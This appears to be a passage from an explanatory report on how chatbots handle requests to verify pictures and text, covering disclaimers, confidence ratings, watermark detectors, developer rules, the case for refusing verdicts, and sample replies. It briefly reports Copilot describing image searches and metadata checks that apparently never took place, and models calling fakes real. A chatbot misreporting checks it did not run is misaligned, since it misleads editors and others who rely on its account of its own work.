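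The evidence that warning notices change behaviour is weak. Medical users ignored ChatGPT's notice, and students in a flight simulator followed wrong instructions just as often when each one carried the word "Verify". The most favourable result comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, in which a disclaimer was the only one of three aids that helped people separate good advice from bad. It helped with logic questions, but not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs. The participants had also answered each question themselves before seeing the advice, which an editor may not do.

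Warnings inside the reply can be more specific, but they can disappear as companies update their models. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tracked how often models added a medical disclaimer. The share of replies with one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for text questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays.

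Losing some of those disclaimers may not have mattered, since reminding people that a chatbot is not a doctor does not help them judge a scan. But the decline shows that a newsroom cannot assume a caveat it saw last year will still appear.

### Stated confidence

A chatbot can express confidence as a percentage, as a label such as "high", or in its choice of words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers.

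Wording that reflects a chatbot's confidence helps somewhat. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. The models' confidence was generally a better guide to accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the gap narrowed for all three models but did not close.

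Even a well-chosen confidence percentage is easy to misunderstand. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One person took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to check again. An editor who reads "95% confident" this way would skip the reverse image search.

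Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without confidence ratings or sources. These additions had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, and the effect vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. An editor has to decide before the truth is known, so the small size of the effect matters more than its disappearance. People were sceptical of medical answers with or without the additions, so the subject may influence their caution more than the design does. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have checked the answer.

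Showing uncertainty in more detail can make people rely more on the AI. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it on the relations between things in the answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

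Giving a percentage for authenticity is also a problem because the chatbot does not know what share of the newsroom's pictures are fake. As the earlier example of the 90% checker showed, the chance that a flagged picture is fake depends partly on that share. Reporting a likelihood ratio would be more honest, but only if somebody had measured one on similar pictures.

### Findings with a stated scope

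A scoped finding reports the result of a particular check along with its limits. OpenAI's help page for its checking tool is a good model for the wording. According to the page, a detected signal means that one of OpenAI's tools probably processed the file, but does not show whether the tool generated the picture or only edited it, who made it or why. If the checking tool detects nothing, the file may still come from OpenAI, for example because the product used was unsupported or cropping damaged the watermark. OpenAI advises people to consider the file's source and context before drawing a conclusion.

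A finding should also state how often the check misses what it looks for. OpenAI now adds a hidden watermark to text that ChatGPT writes for users in the European Union. In its tests, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it recognised 69% of marked texts in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian before any strengthening. Suppose that an unsigned Spanish letter is equally likely to be marked ChatGPT text or unmarked text. Marked text goes undetected 31% of the time, and unmarked text passes 99% of the time, so a "not detected" result gives:

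0.31 / (0.31 + 0.99) = 24%

The result lowers the chance that ChatGPT wrote the letter from 50% to 24%, which is useful but far from proof. It gives no evidence about whether another chatbot or the person named at the bottom wrote it.

No published study appears to have tested how journalists or judges respond to scoped findings about pictures. Such findings could fail in the same way as the detailed uncertainty markings, because a list of completed checks may look so thorough that readers don't investigate further. The chatbot should therefore put the most important missing check near the top of its reply.

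The list of checks must also be accurate. Copilot has described image searches and metadata checks that apparently never took place, so a developer should not let the language model write the list from scratch. The software can instead fill it in from its own record of which tools ran, on which file, and with what result.

### A detector outside the chat

A separate detector, such as a page that accepts a file and displays a fixed message, has no language model to reword the result or add an opinion about the shadows in a picture. This avoids several of the faults that affected watermark checks in Gemini. Schenk found that Gemini repeated the first file's result for later files, and The Intercept got three contradictory answers about one picture.

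OpenAI took this approach with the public checker it launched in May 2026. According to its help page, the company does not keep uploaded files unless the law requires it, and does not train models on them. That matters to a newsroom with a confidential source or a lawyer with a sealed exhibit.

A detector on a separate page can still miss a damaged watermark, and an editor can still misread a missing mark as proof that a picture is real. The editor also has to know which company's detector to try, then leave the chat and upload the file again. Someone with ten minutes may not bother. A chatbot could reduce the effort by linking to the right page and briefly explaining what that detector can and cannot detect.

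### Handing the question on

In a hand-off, the chatbot sends the user to evidence outside the chat, which suits how people already check its answers. In a survey of 1,000 US users, Warren and colleagues found that most verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or opening the sources. Users relied less on the chatbot's stated confidence.

A link can still lead people to trust an answer without checking it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but citations also raised trust when they barely supported the answer. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust replies with references, even invented ones, and that trust usually falls once they check. Seymour and colleagues observed some students who did check, but these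 students went to the same sources that Copilot had used.

A hand-off should therefore be specific and hard to ignore. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence that opened inside the reply than with links to other sites. If a chatbot finds the 2019 original, it should show that picture and its date beside the reader's version in its reply. If it finds nothing, it can suggest search terms or a business to call.

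The order of the suggestions matters too. Google's help page on image checks lists other methods. The first, looking for errors in details such as hands, teeth and shadows, is now one of the least reliable. Reverse image search, which would have exposed the underpass photograph, comes second. The list does not include contacting the person who sent the picture.

### What developers promise

Under OpenAI's rules of October 2025, models should express uncertainty whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and be more explicit when the stakes are high. The rules rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one.

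This ranking does not settle how sure a model must be before it answers. Let *g* be the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one, and *p* the chance of being right, with no answer counted as zero. Answering is worthwhile only if:

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If publishing a fake picture does nine times as much harm as publishing an authentic one does good, an editor should publish only when the probability that the picture is authentic is above 90%. A chatbot can seldom know that probability for an unfamiliar picture, and it doesn't know how the harm compares with the benefit unless the editor explains what is at stake.

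OpenAI's rules include an example close to the editor's problem. A user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. Both a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen count as violations. A chatbot following the same approach with the underpass picture would say that the picture does not show when it was taken, and ask for the original file.

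OpenAI changed the rules again in August 2026, adding a section entitled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". But the company also faces pressure from users to include fewer caveats. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing in response to user feedback. Removing useless caveats is an improvement, but users who find caveats annoying are poor at judging which ones are useless.

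Anthropic asks for a similar balance in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which says Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". Anthropic also expects Claude to be calibrated and forthright, according to thezvi's commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. In its developer guide, Anthropic tells developers that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated, but an editor who uses Claude in an ordinary chat window is unlikely to have read that guide.

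Google's instructions encourage more trust than its watermark check justifies. The help page suggests asking Gemini "Is this a real video?", but the tools it describes only look for Google's watermark and content credentials. Neither check can establish that an unmarked video is real. Yet in one reply to The Intercept, Gemini called a doctored picture authentic.

Chatbots have often fallen short of their makers' rules. OpenAI's models are not supposed to change the facts to suit a user's phrasing or give confident answers they can't support. Yet GPT-5.1 called many fakes real and mostly gave stock reasons, and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every AI-generated crisis video as real. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers asked for verdicts and a chatbot might add caveats in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that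 the rules are partly a target and that its models don't yet follow them perfectly.

### The argument for refusal

The case for refusing a verdict on a picture has five premises:

1. Some people act on the answer without checking it.
2. The chatbot's own inspection is often too weak to justify what they do.
3. They cannot tell from the reply whether the verdict has good support.
4. Disclaimers and confidence ratings do not reliably correct this.
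5. A wrong verdict usually does more harm than no verdict.

If all five hold, a chatbot should not give the verdict.

The first premise is modest and well supported. It can be true even if most people are not gullible, and some professionals resist a machine's advice even when the advice is right. The third premise also holds for most replies about pictures, since "natural lighting" appears in support of both right and wrong verdicts. The studies of disclaimers and confidence support the fourth, although a future design might work better.

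The case for a chatbot calling itself unfit to judge depends on the question. It is very strong when the question is where and when a photograph was taken and the chatbot has found no outside evidence. It is weaker for whether AI made a portrait, since the best models now outperform most people in tests. It is weakest for whether AI wrote ordinary English prose, where the best models now make few mistakes. Refusing to discuss AI-written text at all would throw away a fairly good test, so it seems better for the chatbot to give a finding on that question alone, with a measured error rate. The finding should not extend to who wrote a letter or whether its contents are true.

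The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because the harm of refusing depends on what the user does next.

#### Users may turn to something worse

If a chatbot declines to give a verdict, an editor may try another chatbot that answers more readily, or an "AI detector" that misses almost all AI-generated material. Declining may therefore lead the editor to rely on a less accurate tool.

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong verdict in 20% of cases, and some users respond to a refusal by switching to a tool that is wrong in 40%. If the other users check properly or leave the picture out, refusing reduces the number of wrong decisions only when fewer than half of users switch. No study appears to have measured this share for pictures. The risk of switching is a good reason to include a specific next step in a refusal, because users then have less reason to look for another chatbot. It does not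 justify unsupported verdicts, since every company could excuse its own by pointing to a worse competitor.

#### Refusals may hide real help

A chatbot can decline to call an unverified photograph genuine and still read a shop sign in it for the editor or suggest the town where it was taken. Refusing to discuss the photograph at all would withhold that help, which is a serious drawback. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention even if it answers part of the question, provided it doesn't settle the part that has no answer.

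If a chatbot detects six fingers on one hand in a picture, it should report this even if it cannot prove that AI made the picture. It should point to the hand, which the editor can see, without calling the picture "fake", because a real photograph can also appear to show an extra finger if two people's hands overlap.

#### Constant doubt helps those who deny genuine evidence

Suppose a freelancer's photograph shows a police officer striking a protester. The police upload it to a chatbot and publish its reply, "I cannot confirm that this is real." Readers may take this as a finding that the photograph is fake, although the chatbot would give the same reply about any picture.

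If a chatbot is equally likely to refuse a verdict on real and fake pictures, its refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. But if it refuses mainly when a picture looks suspicious, the refusal becomes evidence of fakery, and people will reasonably read it that way. Applying the same refusal rule to every picture therefore protects genuine pictures better than refusing when one looks suspicious.

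The wording also needs to avoid suggesting that the picture is either real or fake. A reply can state that the lack of a verdict is not a sign of fakery, then name evidence that could support the picture's authenticity, such as the original file, frames taken before and after, or a valid content credential. Someone who wants to mislead can still crop that statement out of a screenshot, so the objection keeps some force, especially against a chatbot that offers only doubt.

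### Can a chatbot recognise a forensic request?

An editor, a detective or someone who is just curious might ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, and the picture seldom shows which of them is asking. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high, but a model can't apply that rule without information about how the user will use the answer.

A model may not be careful even when a request has a clear practical purpose. The models that Okumura tested mostly dropped their warnings about weak evidence when asked for practical advice. When asked for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale, they kept the warning in only one of 200 replies.

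Okumura followed each practical answer with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and this restored the warning in 71% to 100% of cases. A developer could have the software send a similar follow-up before an editor sees a reply about a picture. This would need testing on pictures, because the study used business statistics. The follow-up could also make a model abandon a correct observation, because models often change their answers when challenged.

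A better rule would depend on the kind of question, because a chatbot can detect that someone is asking whether a picture is genuine or where it came from without having to estimate the stakes. If every such question gets a reply limited to what the chatbot can assess, an editor is protected without having to explain that the picture is for a bulletin, and someone asking about a cat photo loses only a few seconds. The rule will still miss some indirect requests, such as "Write a caption for this photo of Station Road this morning." The chatbot should treat the place and time in that request as the user's claims and not repeat them as fact.

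A company that builds a product for newsrooms or courts knows who its customers are, so it has less excuse for missing the stakes. It can add standing instructions to every conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that carefully written instructions made models abstain more often but did not fix the underlying weakness, so the company should also test the finished product on real pictures, fake ones, and real ones with false captions.

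If the model fails to recognise a forensic request, the developer is responsible for the unsupported verdict. The developer chose the default reply, can measure how often it is wrong, and can correct it for every user at once. The developer is more responsible if its help page suggested the question. A warning in a developer guide does not remove this responsibility, because the people most likely to be misled will not see it.

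The editor remains responsible for publishing. Only the editor knows that a bulletin is due and can call somebody on Station Road, and the newsroom must allow time for the call. A judge or lawyer likewise cannot pass the decision to a chatbot, especially when its output recommends outside verification, as Copilot's did when a New York judge questioned it. But the user's duty to check does not excuse a product that makes checking seem unnecessary.

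### Two replies to one question

Suppose the editor uploads the photograph of the flooded underpass and writes: "A reader sent this from Station Road this morning. Is it real? We're on air in ten minutes." A poor reply would be:

> Yes, this appears to be a genuine photograph. The reflections and lighting look natural, and I found no AI watermark or signs of editing. I'm 95% confident. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

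A good one would be:

> The picture alone can't show whether this is Station Road this morning. It is unverified, which does not mean that it is fake. The quickest checks are a reverse image search and a call to a business on Station Road. It would also help to ask the sender for the original file. The sign on the right seems to read "FARMACIA", and you could enlarge it and compare it with the shops there. Google's SynthID checker found no mark from Google's tools, but another company's AI could have made the picture. I have not searched for earlier copies, and I received no camera data.

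The poor reply answers a narrower question than the editor asked. A camera took the photograph, so "genuine" is correct in one sense, but the editor will take it to mean that Station Road is flooded. The good reply repeats the place and time, which makes the missing evidence obvious. Its second sentence also makes it harder for anyone to quote the reply as proof of a fake.

A chatbot should also limit its statement about watermarks to what was checked. "No AI watermark" suggests that it looked for every company's mark. A good reply names the checker and what it covers, and states that nobody in the chat has yet searched for earlier copies. The software should fill in these details from its record of the tools it ran.

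The good reply points the editor to a sign in the picture, which is quick to check, whereas the poor reply gives only reasons that the editor can't quickly test. If the sign has an Italian or Spanish word for a pharmacy, that would be a good reason to call the sender again before the bulletin, though it would not prove that the picture came from abroad.

The good reply gives no percentage because nobody has measured how often the chatbot is right about similar pictures with similar captions. It also gives two checks that the editor can start immediately, instead of general advice to verify. The checks come before the technical findings because an editor in a hurry may read only the first few lines.

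The good reply is more than twice as long as the poor one, and the chatbot may have misread the sign. If so, the editor will find out by enlarging the picture. Nothing in the poor reply would lead the editor to discover that the picture was taken in 2019.
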